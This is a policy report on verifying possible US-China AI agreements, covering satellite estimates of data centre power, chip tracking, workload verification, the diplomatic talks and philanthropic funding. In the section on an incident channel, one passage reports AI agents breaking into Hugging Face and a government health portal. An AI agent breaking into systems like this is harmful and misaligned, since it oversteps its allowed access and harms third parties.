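Suppose two governments agree to limit every site to 600 megawatts of IT power, and outside analysts estimate that one site has 500. Epoch says that about 80 per cent of its estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the site's real power would probably lie between 357 megawatts (500 ÷ 1.4) and 700 (500 × 1.4). The limit falls well inside that range, so the estimate cannot show that the site complies. Epoch has narrowed its range since PurePC's *Satelity zdemaskują ukryte fabryki AI*, a Polish press report, gave it as 66 to 150 per cent of the estimate,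 which would be 330 to 750 megawatts for this site.

We can roughly calculate the risk by assuming that the true value is as likely to be 1.4 times higher than the estimate as 1.4 times lower, and that the errors follow a log-normal distribution. The site would then have about a one in four chance of being over the limit. Analysts would need an estimate below about 430 megawatts to be 90 per cent sure that a site complied, and one above 840 to be 90 per cent sure that it did not.

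More evidence helps if it is independent. Four independent estimates of 500 megawatts, each as good as Epoch's, would narrow the range to between 423 and 592 megawatts, with the upper end just below the limit. In practice, the errors often have a common cause, a problem JASON warned about with sensors that have the same fault. For example, a developer who wants spare capacity may order both a larger substation and more chillers, and analysts would then overestimate the computing equipment from either one.

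Epoch had six sources for the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, including direct reports of its power capacity. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts of total power per building, and Epoch chose 147. An error within that range would be acceptable for many purposes, but few sites are so well documented.

### How much of the world Epoch covers

Press reports in late 2025 disagreed about whether Epoch had found about 15 per cent of the world's AI compute or missed about 15 per cent. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quoted Epoch as saying that "this subset" was 15 per cent. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, later wrote that a "hidden subset" of sites accounted for roughly 15 per cent, apparently taking the phrase to mean the undiscovered sites.

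Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) describes a database of 13 American sites. Together they had the equivalent of about 2.5 million H100s, or about 15 per cent of the AI computing power that chip manufacturers had delivered worldwide.

Coverage has grown quickly since then. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* estimated that it covered 44 per cent of the world's AI compute, across 86 sites. By 6 November the estimate was 45 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence range of 30 to 78 per cent.

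In its latest count, Epoch AI lists 99 sites with a combined 15.7 gigawatts of IT power. The table shows the five largest sites, all American, plus two in Inner Mongolia. The last column is calculated from the two before it.

| Site | IT power (megawatts) | Compute (thousands of H100-equivalents) | H100-equivalents per megawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475 | 1,184 |
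| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon) | 1,037 | 818 | 789 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas (Oracle) | 824 | 1,019 | 1,237 |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | 676 | 770 | 1,139 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | 636 | 769 | 1,209 |
| Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia (VNET) | 221 | 123 | 557 |
| Horinger, Inner Mongolia (Huawei) | 170 | 81 | 476 |

Colossus 2 gets about two and a half times as much compute per megawatt as Horinger, mainly because Horinger's Huawei chips are less efficient. A limit on electricity would therefore allow American companies more compute than Chinese ones. Checking a limit on chips would depend on the least certain part of Epoch's method.

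Epoch is better at showing what companies have built than at predicting when they will finish. In November 2025 it expected Prometheus to reach a gigawatt of total power in May 2026. The latest count is 676 megawatts of IT power, which implies 811 to 1,014 megawatts of total power, since total power is usually 20 to 50 per cent higher. Prometheus therefore probably missed that date by several months.

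### Where images contradicted the companies

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* covered two sites, one under construction in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates and xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, Tennessee. Its author thanks Korda for his help and had worked on Epoch's satellite images, so the study is not an independent check on Epoch. It mainly compared dated images with public statements to find claims that did not match.

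Khazna, a data centre company, announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt facility at Ajman. A free Copernicus image from the day before shows disturbed ground and the outline of the site, so that claim was true. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows bare earth where the foundations were unfinished, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it would have to be something very different from the building's frame.

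Khazna had also promised to open the site by September 2025. In the April announcement it gave December 2026 as the completion date for an initial phase. The images make the later date much more plausible, since the company was still putting up steel in August 2025. This kind of check is useful to anyone who relies on announcements to compare countries' AI capacity. However, this is only one building, and the company changed its schedule before the images could have shown the delay.

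According to the Federation's study, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines in Memphis, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. After public complaints, xAI began to remove the extra turbines, and that July it received approval for 15 permanent ones. A satellite image from October shows 12.

This is closer to verification than anything else outsiders have done with data centres, because the permit gave them a written limit to check against. But the crucial pictures came from an aeroplane that campaigners had sent over the site, and foreign analysts could not do the same over a Chinese data centre. The author argues that satellite images could also have shown the number of turbines, which is plausible, since the later count of 12 came from a satellite image.

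The study also estimated from its size that a new substation in Memphis could supply about 150 megawatts. The local utility had announced the same figure five months before the image was taken, so this was not a blind test. Epoch's power estimates for the site ranged from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with an expected 300.

*Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) measured pollution from the power plant that supplies xAI's larger site, Colossus 2, using a NASA satellite that provides hourly readings for most of the United States. The paper found that the plant's nitrogen oxide emissions rose as it increased its output, to levels far higher than its permit implied. Unlike a photograph of parked generators, these measurements show that equipment is running. The method works only where a data centre gets its power from a large gas plant that the satellite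 can distinguish from other sources, with each pixel covering 2 by 4.5 kilometres.

### What remains out of sight

Small sites are the hardest to find. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) discusses a classifier that sorts data centres from other buildings in satellite images. All four data centres it missed had less than 10 megawatts of capacity. Epoch acknowledges that the many sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount of compute.

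A company or government that wanted to avoid attention could spread its chips across smaller sites. Twenty sites of 50 megawatts would have as much power as a single gigawatt site, but each could pass for an ordinary industrial building. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that developers are getting better at training a model across many smaller clusters, which makes searching for large ones less useful. It says satellite images are most useful when combined with inspections of suspect sites.

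Researchers disagree about how well images can distinguish AI sites from other data centres. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says images are unlikely to be enough. Epoch's analysts believe that dense cooling reveals AI sites, and they used it to exclude part of the Horinger campus. Their argument is persuasive for the newest and most power-hungry sites, but weaker for Amazon's standard buildings, which can hold tens of thousands of AI chips without obvious fans outside. The Federation's study adds that analysts may not recognise even a large data centre unless they are told where to look.

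Images also rarely show who is using a site. Owners rent chips to AI companies under contracts that are often secret, so Epoch AI may know a building's power fairly well without knowing which company trains its models there. Epoch's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* names ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, as both the owner and the user of the chips, but marks each as "speculative".

Outsiders also cannot tell what the chips are being used for. The same chips can be used to train a new model, answer customers' questions or run scientific simulations. Thermal images might show that a building is in use, because constant cooling keeps it at a steady temperature. SatVu, a British company, launched a satellite in March 2026 that can take thermal images at a resolution of 3.5 metres. But a building used to train a dangerous model could look just as warm as one used to run a chatbot. Telling them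 apart requires workload verification, which needs information from inside the site.

Even a perfect count of chips would not reveal how capable the resulting AI systems are. If researchers find a way to train the same model with half the computing, an unchanged site can do what once required a site twice its size. A limit on compute would therefore gradually become less strict as algorithms improved, and satellites could not show by how much. Missile silos do not pose this problem, because a silo that holds one missile today will still hold one next year.

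### The United States, China and everywhere else

Most of Epoch AI's sites are in the United States, with 37 of the 99 in five states. American sites are also easier to check. For one of them, Epoch cites a draft air permit that gives details of the cooling towers, so its analysts did not have to rely on a satellite image alone. At Ulanqab they relied on images, the cooling model and estimates of which chips were available. The latest high-resolution image was almost six months old when Epoch updated the page in October 2026.

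Horinger was somewhat better documented, thanks to company disclosures and a local government notice about one of the buildings. But such information depends on what Chinese officials and companies choose to publish. The database therefore reflects the same difference between open and closed societies that bothered American arms negotiators.

China's total compute is very uncertain. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reports two separate estimates, one based on the supply of chips and the other on the needs of China's AI models. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, but ChinaTalk is confident only that the figure is within a factor of ten. It does not know how many chips smugglers have brought into China or how many chips in other countries Chinese companies use remotely.

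If that estimate is right, Horinger and Ulanqab contain about 7 per cent of China's compute. Adding the 151,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei hopes to have at another campus, Wuhu, by December 2027 would raise the share to only about 13 per cent. These percentages slightly understate the sites' share of the compute inside China, because ChinaTalk's total includes chips abroad. Even so, outsiders have probably identified a much smaller share of China's compute than of America's.

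Comparing electricity gives a similar result. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* uses Epoch's data on chip owners to estimate that China has around 11 per cent of the world's AI compute, measured by power. Horinger and Ulanqab together have 391 megawatts, or 2.5 per cent of the IT power in Epoch's database.

Epoch AI is trying to correct the imbalance by including smaller sites abroad than it would in the United States. By August 2026 it covered sites in North America, Europe and Asia, according to its *AI Data Centers*. Counting by country can still mislead. An earlier version of the list puts Malaysia's DayOne Nusajaya site at 473 megawatts, more than Horinger and Ulanqab combined. If foreign companies rent the site's chips, a national total for Malaysia would reveal little about who controls the compute.

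This weakens the claim that open-source monitoring has already given rivals a shared baseline for AI. American negotiators could not accept the database as a measure of China's compute, because most of that compute is missing from it. Chinese negotiators could object that an American institute compiled it from images sold by Western companies. But they might also welcome a count that makes their country look far behind, just as they might welcome the low estimate of loaded missile silos.

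A more modest baseline would be easier to agree on. It could list sites above, say, 100 megawatts, with their locations, dated images and a range for each site's power. Chinese researchers could check Epoch's figures and add American sites that Epoch had missed. The list would need to date every figure, because Colossus 2 grew from 946 to 1,246 megawatts between two recent versions of Epoch's database.

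## What an AI agreement would need beyond open sources

A shared list of large data centres would give negotiators a starting point for an AI agreement. How much more they would need depends on what governments promise. Governments could promise to announce large training runs (the long computations that produce new AI models), to cap the amount of compute, or not to train models for certain tasks, such as designing biological weapons.

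Daley considers a promise by the United States and China to each declare in advance any training run that would use more than a set amount of computation. Undeclared runs above that size would be illegal, but neither country would have to slow down. Daley thinks rivals might accept this if both feared being surprised and neither expected a small lead to last. A government that expected its lead to become permanent would have no reason to warn its rival.

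A cap could apply to the chips a country owns or to the computation in a single training run. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, limits single runs, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of a computer's arithmetic. The draft would ban runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted. The ceiling is low, since training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times as much computation.

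| Promise | What open sources can supply | What needs access or chip records | What needs workload verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Announce large training runs | Which sites are big enough, and roughly when they opened | The number and type of chips, including those at small sites | When a run began, how large it was and whether several sites shared it |
| Cap the chips a country owns | The location and power of large sites, and a rough chip count | An exact count, and sales records from chip factories | Little, if the cap covers every AI chip whatever its use |
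| Cap the computation in one run | An upper limit, from the size of the site | The number and type of chips | How much computation each run used |
| Limit what models may be trained to do | The behaviour of models that companies release | Unreleased models, and interviews with staff | Which data and code went into a model, and whether the model that inspectors tested is the one in use |

### From a building to a training run

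A building reveals little about a training run, which can finish within hours and leave the building looking the same. If an H100 chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, about 40 per cent of its peak, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 694,000 chip-hours. A group of 5,000 chips would need six days, and Huawei's Horinger campus could finish in under nine hours. Colossus 2 would need about half an hour if its operators could spread the work perfectly across all its chips.

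The same arithmetic may explain why the draft treaty would ban any group of more than 16 H100s outside monitored sites. Sixteen chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025 and are too few for any satellite to find, would take five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP but only 18 days to reach 10²².

Open sources are more useful for monitoring a cap on the number of chips, because a country's stock changes over months rather than hours. But given Epoch AI's error ranges, outsiders could detect only large violations at the sites they know about. Detecting smaller violations, or any at unknown sites, would depend on inspectors and chip records.

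The National Institute for Public Policy (2026) rejects counting and capping. It argues that this approach suits weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology, and countries compete over the chips, factories, talent and energy behind it. This is a good objection to a cap on all chips, which would also restrict companies and scientists who use them for harmless work. It is a weaker objection to a promise to announce large runs, because that would not stop anyone from building or using chips.

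Daley borrows a comparison from the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe. Missile silos are easy to recognise and have no civilian use. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspectors who check it may learn valuable commercial secrets. A training cluster falls somewhere between the two, because it is a large industrial installation but the same chips may serve customers, scientists and the military.

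### Where the verification studies place outside information

In 2024 Wasil, Reed and colleagues suggested that electricity use might help reveal secret data centres. Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart doubt this in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. They calculate that 5,000 H100s need only about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, and cite an estimate that about 500 data centres worldwide already have more than 10 megawatts. A government could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites of 5,000 each and link them for one training run. Scher and Thiergart think a state determined to cheat would pay the extra cost, even if it were 30 per cent.

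Inspectors would therefore track the chips instead of looking for data centres. Fewer than 20 factories make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could record each new chip there and follow it to a data centre. Countries would declare where their existing chips were, and inspectors would check a random sample and install cameras to make sure nobody moved them. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start a register of chips within a year, if they had the political will. Chips that securely report their location would take at least two years.

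Scher and Thiergart write that searching for secret sites might help but is unlikely to be "load-bearing". They make an exception for an agreement that only required finding sites with more than 50,000 chips. By their figures, such a site would need at least 60 megawatts, enough to give outsiders a reasonable chance of noticing it. But the exception might not last. They cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of ability to a third each year, so a task that took 50,000 chips would need about 5,600 two years later.

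Companies bought millions of chips before anyone kept a register of them, and open sources could be most useful in accounting for these chips. The draft treaty lists open-source intelligence among the ways to locate existing chips, along with mandatory reporting, supply-chain records, spying, power monitoring, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections. Public estimates would give inspectors a total to compare with a government's first declaration. Once factory records covered most of the chips in use, inspectors would need outside estimates less.

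Mauricio Baker and four colleagues give outside information an even smaller role in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*. They describe six "layers" of verification, each of which could in principle detect violations without the others:

- security features inside the chips, which record what the chips do
- devices that intercept data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical signs of activity, such as power use
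- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information among 15 supplementary ways to verify an AI agreement, which are either too limited to handle any part of verification alone or too easy to evade. They see these two sources mainly as a way to choose suspect sites for inspection.

They also explain why a monitoring method may still be useful even if a government can evade it. A government that feared satellites could build a data centre under water, but few companies have done this, so it would have to involve one of them, and somebody there might talk to inspectors or a foreign intelligence agency. Outside monitoring would then have made cheating more expensive and brought more people into the secret, even though no satellite detected the site.

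All these researchers treat outside information as a source of leads for inspectors. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because they know each other's work well. Scher co-wrote both the study with Thiergart and the draft treaty, and Baker and colleagues thank him and Thiergart for their help. The proposals also exist only on paper, and Scher and Thiergart say that most of the methods they describe need years of research before anyone could use them.

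### How inspectors could check what chips are doing

Workload verification starts with a declaration in which the owner of a data centre lists what its chips did. Inspectors can test whether the list is true by rerunning parts of a declared task on computers that both sides trust and comparing the results. They can test whether it is complete by measuring the total work the chips did and checking whether the declared tasks account for it.

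The second test has to be very precise. A site with 10,000 H100s has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If inspectors could account for 90 per cent of them, the other 720,000 would be enough for a run above the draft treaty's ceiling. At Horinger, 1.2 per cent unaccounted for would be enough. Baker and colleagues accept that external sensors leave fairly large errors, and think these sensors suit agreements that can tolerate a small share of undeclared computing.

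Inspectors could avoid some of this measurement by restricting what the chips can do. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups (of 128, for example), with fast links inside each group and very slow links to the outside. The slow links could carry a chatbot's answers to its users but not the much larger flow of data that groups must exchange to train a model together. Inspectors would need to visit and watch the equipment but would not have to read the company's code.

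A limit on what models may be trained to do is harder to check. Measuring the computation used in training is not enough, because a forbidden model can be small. Inspectors would have to establish which data and code produced the model and then test its abilities, without learning enough to copy it. Some Nvidia chips can already run a program that both sides have approved while hiding the model from the tester. Scher and Thiergart doubt that current chips could resist attacks by the best-equipped intelligence agencies. They also say the science of testing models is at an early stage, so even a secure test might miss a dangerous ability.

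Independent researchers can test publicly released models, sometimes within days of release, but they cannot test models that a company or an army keeps to itself. Baker and colleagues note that sudden scientific, economic or military advances might reveal a secret model, but by then it may already have done harm.

People inside the companies may be the best source of information in the near future. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, and building a large model involves many potential witnesses. OpenAI credited 287 of its own contributors to GPT-4, and Google credited 1,254 to its first Gemini models. But as AI systems take over more of the research, fewer people will know what a company is training.

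### What nuclear inspections suggest

Baker studied nuclear verification before AI, and Baker's later work borrows several practices from that field. IAEA inspectors use cameras that reveal tampering, and they check a plant's design during construction to make sure it has no hidden rooms or pipes. Both practices could work at data centres. Inspectors could compare the owner's floor plan with dated satellite images taken before the roof went on.

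The IAEA has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work. Baker and colleagues conclude that an international AI inspectorate would also depend on such tips. They expect countries with weak intelligence services to rely on the United States to watch China and on China to watch the United States. Public data could make these countries less dependent by letting them check at least some of what the two powers told them. This may be outside monitoring's most useful contribution to an agreement whose main members have their own spy satellites.

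Tips are useful only if inspectors can follow them up, and Iran refused to let them do so at the Isfahan tunnels. An AI agreement would need rules on how quickly inspectors could enter a suspect site and what a refusal would mean. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a sign of a violation, as nuclear inspectors can.

These rules would have to work faster than the nuclear ones, because a training run doesn't leave lasting physical traces in a building the way uranium does. If an operator erases its records, inspectors who arrive 24 days later may find only ordinary chips doing routine work, while copies of the finished model are elsewhere. Daley argues that an agreement must therefore provide a way to detect a forbidden run while it is under way. Outside monitoring is particularly bad at this because it mostly records construction.

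### When better analysis makes inspections more costly

Daley argues that progress in AI could worsen Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between transparency and security. Software that can detect a forbidden training run from scattered clues can also extract secrets from data that a government handed over only to show compliance. Regular reports of chip use might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of idle or broken chips might show how reliable a country's computing would be in a crisis. A rival could also store the data and analyse them years later with better systems.

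Daley expects this to set off a cycle. A government that fears what its rival could infer will hand over less data, so the rival will be less sure that the government is complying. Politicians who dislike the agreement will use this doubt to demand stronger proof, as opponents did in 1963 over the number of inspections. Stronger proof requires more access, which renews the government's fear of what its rival could infer. Daley concludes that "a technically stronger monitor can therefore narrow the space for agreement."

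The earlier example, in which a deal worth 20 to each side needed a total detection probability of 0.4, shows when he would be right. Suppose better analysis raises outsiders' probability of detection above 0.25 but also doubles the disclosure cost of inspections, from 8 to 16 for every 0.1 they add to the total probability.

| Detection by outsiders | Disclosure cost per 0.1 | Total cost of inspections | What the deal is worth to each side |
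|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8 | 12 | 8 |
| 0.30 | 16 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.35 | 16 | 8 | 12 |

If outside detection rises only to 0.30, the deal loses half its value even though inspectors have less to do. If it rises to 0.35, both sides gain. So the outcome depends on which effect grows faster, and Daley does not try to measure either. He shows that better monitoring can hurt an agreement, but not that it usually will.

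Daley calls his main remedy "filterability". Inspectors should receive only the answer to the question in the agreement, such as whether a run stayed below the threshold, and the inspected country should be able to check what they collected and kept. Researchers have reduced leaks of other information in six small verification tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this would work against a hostile state. He also wants experts to test methods of cheating before negotiations begin, under rules that both sides have accepted, so that opponents cannot keep inventing new technical objections. The seismologists who prepared the test-ban network did similar work, but it took them two decades. Daley thinks AI needs much shorter rounds of testing, which could begin with unofficial groups.

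Outside monitoring avoids part of this problem. An analyst can count cooling towers without entering the building, and inspectors do not have to collect facts that outsiders have already established. If a site's location and approximate power are already public, a government reveals little by declaring them. This applies more to the United States than to China.

But outsiders' data can also make official data more revealing. Suppose the owner of Colossus 2 told inspectors only how much computing it did each week. A rival could compare these totals with the hourly satellite readings of pollution from the site's power plant, and might work out when training runs started and stopped. An inspectorate can agree to delete what it collects, but it can't delete what research institutes have already published. Negotiators would have to assume that a rival could combine every official report with everything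 already public.

Outside monitoring reduces what a government loses by admitting that a data centre exists, but it may increase what the government loses by describing the work inside. Monitoring is therefore a better complement to simple declarations, such as a list of sites, than to detailed records of chip use.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

AI talks between the United States and China have so far covered warnings and good practice rather than limits on compute. In 2024 President Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that little more followed until May 2026, when President Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to start a dialogue between their governments. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models away from non-state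 groups.

The two presidents set up the dialogue at their next summit, in Washington in September. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House uses Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", instead of AI. The governments would exchange views on risks and benefits and create a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. In November Bessent said he expected the two governments to share methods for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026).

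According to both announcements, another exchange would take place by the end of November. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, but it is unclear whether officials also held the promised dialogue session. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reports that, by China's account of the summit, the two sides pledged to cooperate more on AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent's statement that the presidents also agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* adds that no written statement from the talks included this promise.

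TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check the agreement. Open sources would barely help, because a satellite can photograph a missile launcher but cannot show whether an officer or a program decided to fire it.

None of these public statements mentions independent counts of data centres, either as a reason to negotiate or as a reason not to. Officials had little reason to mention them, because the announced talks do not cover limits on chips. Unlike in the Open Skies dispute, there is no treaty that outside monitoring could replace, and officials have not yet proposed inspections that it could support or replace.

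The political obstacles are large. Trump said in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, while China wants the United Nations to have a central role, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Chris McGuire, a former American security official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the two countries can achieve given their relationship. He told a panel that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

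The United States also restricts sales of advanced chips to China, and tightened the rules on renting them abroad just before the Shenzhen meeting. Public estimates of Chinese compute could help it enforce these restrictions, which gives China a reason to hide its chips even if it would accept a limit. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could verify how Chinese buyers used American chips, it could sell more of them and still keep them out of forbidden projects. But China would have to admit the equipment or inspectors needed for workload verification.

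A channel for reporting incidents is a more realistic first step. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree which ones to share. He thinks a likely trigger would be an AI agent, a program that acts on its own, breaking into computers in the other country. Outsiders could partly check whether a government reported such cases, because the victims often notice. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in 2026, Australia said that another OpenAI agent had breached a government health portal.

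An incident that never leaves the laboratory harms no one outside it, so the other government would have to rely on the developer's own report. Triolo expects the channel to last only if both governments can protect the sensitive information they send through it.

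## What funders of AI safety could support, and how to decide

No AI treaty yet funds inspectors or the research they would need. Private donors therefore have a good deal of influence over how much outsiders can see and how well prepared inspectors would be if governments asked for them.

### Who pays now

In March 2026 Coefficient Giving, an American funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, gave Epoch AI $2.74 million for a public data centre tracker. Epoch AI's *Our funding* also lists $22.7 million in general support from the same donor in October. This general support covers all of Epoch's research, not only data centres, and is more than four times Epoch's total 2025 spending as reported in its *2025 impact report* (2026).

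Other donors have backed research on verification inside data centres. In 2025 Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors, offered between $2 million and $10 million for work on "hardware-enabled mechanisms", changes to AI chips or their software that make it easier to check how owners use the chips. Its *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* gives a possible treaty between the United States and China as one reason for the research. In its *Application Announcement* for a 2024 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund also asked for hardware that could help several countries verify an AI agreement while protecting private data.

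| Donor | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $2.74 million (March 2026) | Public data centre tracker |
| Coefficient Giving | Epoch AI | $22.7 million (October 2026) | General support |
| Longview's donors | Open call | $2–10 million offered (2025) | Verification hardware |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $1.61 million (2025) | General support |
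| Survival and Flourishing Fund | RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center | $1.02 million (2025) | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Oxford China Policy Lab | $719,000 (2025) | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | OAISIS, which supports AI whistleblowers | $251,000 (2025) | General support |
| Several, including AI company employees | AVERI | $7.5 million (by January 2026) | Audits of AI companies |

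The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in grants in 2025, some of them conditional, according to its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. The announcement names a single donor, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* counts about 86 per cent of the total as going to AI. Tallinn reserved none of the grants for verification, so nobody outside the recipients knows how much of the money goes to it. SFF expects to distribute between $20 million and $40 million in 2026, again from Tallinn.

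Some related work could also help. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) describes the launch of AVERI by Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research. The Decoder reports that AVERI has raised $7.5 million to promote outside audits of AI developers. Auditors would learn how to examine a company's models without leaking them, a skill treaty inspectors would also need. But a company that invites auditors in is much easier to inspect than a hostile state. *Scaling Trust call for proposals*, from the British government research agency ARIA, is less closely related to treaties. It covers software that lets AI agents negotiate with each other and check what was agreed.

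### Dependence on a few donors

Epoch AI has reported about $50.1 million in donations of $70,000 or more since 2022. Coefficient Giving gave $47.8 million of this, or about 96 per cent. The list leaves out smaller gifts and paid contracts, so Coefficient Giving's share of Epoch's total income is lower. In 2025, it still gave about $8.6 million of the $10.3 million Epoch raised.

Nuclear weapons policy shows the risk to a field in this position. The MacArthur Foundation was for years the largest private funder of American work on the subject. In 2021 it announced that it would leave the field after a final round of grants, although the nuclear danger had not passed and no other foundation was ready to replace the money. In 2025 Longview helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy.

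A similar exit would do more damage to AI monitoring. Missile silos stay in place for decades, so an old map of them is still useful. But Epoch's figure for Colossus 2 rose by almost a third between two recent versions of its database. If Epoch's main donor left and updates stopped, the database would be badly out of date within a year.

Tallinn's fund has tried one remedy, matching pledges, which add to whatever an organisation raises from others, up to a limit. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute can collect $1.39 million of its $1.61 million only by finding other donors. Matching encourages organisations to find more donors, but many of those donors may belong to the same small community and lose interest at the same time. A large funder could also commit money for several years, give a year's notice before leaving, and pay a university to keep a copy of the data and methods.

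Shared funding and staff also make it harder to get a second opinion. The Federation of American Scientists study of data centres began as a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, to which Tallinn's fund recommended $756,000 in 2025. The study's author had also worked on Epoch's satellite images. None of this suggests that anyone distorted the findings, but a donor who wants an independent check on Epoch should look for a team with different staff and funders.

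### What the money could buy

| Option | If governments negotiate a treaty | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Compute database | A total to compare with each government's first declaration | Better estimates for legislators and researchers |
| Coverage of China and other thinly covered countries | A baseline that includes both rivals | Less guessing about who is ahead and by how much |
| Analysts outside the West | Figures that more governments can check for themselves, and people who could become inspectors | More say for other countries in what analysts watch |
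| Archived, authenticated images | Evidence of how a building looked before its roof went on | Evidence that survives an imagery blackout |
| Methods for inspectors | Procedures with known error rates, ready to write into the text | More reliable public estimates |
| Workload verification | A way to check what the chips are doing | Protection of AI models against theft, and enforcement of chip export rules |

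People already read Epoch AI's compute database, even without a treaty. Luke Muehlhauser, who manages AI governance grants at Coefficient Giving, told Epoch that the funder often uses figures from its reports in forecasts. A policy specialist in Berlin said that a report based on Epoch's data had informed conversations with senior German policymakers. Epoch chose these testimonials, and none comes from an arms control negotiator. They show that officials hear about the figures, but they aren't evidence that officials act differently as a result.

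Another donor would probably not make the database much better. In January 2026 Epoch was looking for $3 million and thought it could use a further $10 million. Coefficient Giving has since given it $26 million. New money would mainly make Epoch less dependent on Coefficient Giving.

China is a clearer gap. Epoch listed satellite tracking of China and other countries among the programmes that larger donations would allow, and the tracker grant followed two months later. The two Chinese sites discussed earlier probably hold only about 7 per cent of China's compute. The price of images is unlikely to be the obstacle. The Federation puts it at about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Monthly images of 100 sites of five square kilometres each would cover 6,000 square kilometres a year and cost $90,000 at the lowest price, or $1.8 million at $300 per square kilometre. Analysts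 also need to know where to look. Local documents helped at Horinger, so people who can find and read such documents in Chinese may add more than extra images would.

Researchers inside China could do this best, but publishing the location of sensitive sites might put them at legal risk. A donor could instead pay Chinese researchers to check Epoch's data on American sites, and pay analysts in countries such as Singapore or Brazil to study sites in both China and the United States. *Societal Verification of Nuclear Disarmament in the 21st Century* suggests a regional conference to explore such work, and notes that Brazil already shares images from its satellites. A UN office trains developing countries to use satellite data for economic and social purposes, but its mandate excludes security monitoring. A private donor could pay for training in security monitoring.

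Archiving cannot wait, because nobody can photograph a building's foundations once the roof is on. Old images are often cheap or free, and the Federation used only free ones to follow construction at Ajman. But an old image is available only if someone took it at the time and the company still sells it. Planet's customers lost access to several weeks of past images in 2026. An archive that had already bought copies could have kept them, if its licence allowed.

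The archive could publish a hash of an image file on the day it bought it, as in the silo demonstrations, which would expose any later change. To show that the image was genuine when bought, the archive would also need the imaging company's digital signature or a picture of the same place from another company.

Inspectors could adopt outsiders' methods only if someone had tested them. The Federation's study divides construction into eight visible stages, from clearing the site to commissioning. Different analysts could apply these stages to the same images to see whether they agreed. Estimates of power need a blind test, in which a company gives a neutral party the true figure for a site, analysts publish their estimate, and the neutral party then reveals the true figure.

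Even a small programme of blind tests would give much better evidence of a method's accuracy than the two cases in which Epoch has learned the true cooling capacity. A method that comes within a factor of 1.4 of the true capacity only half the time would still get two sites out of two right one time in four, but it would get at least 16 out of 20 right less than 1 per cent of the time. The main difficulty would be persuading companies to reveal their figures, and a donor with good contacts in the industry might manage that.

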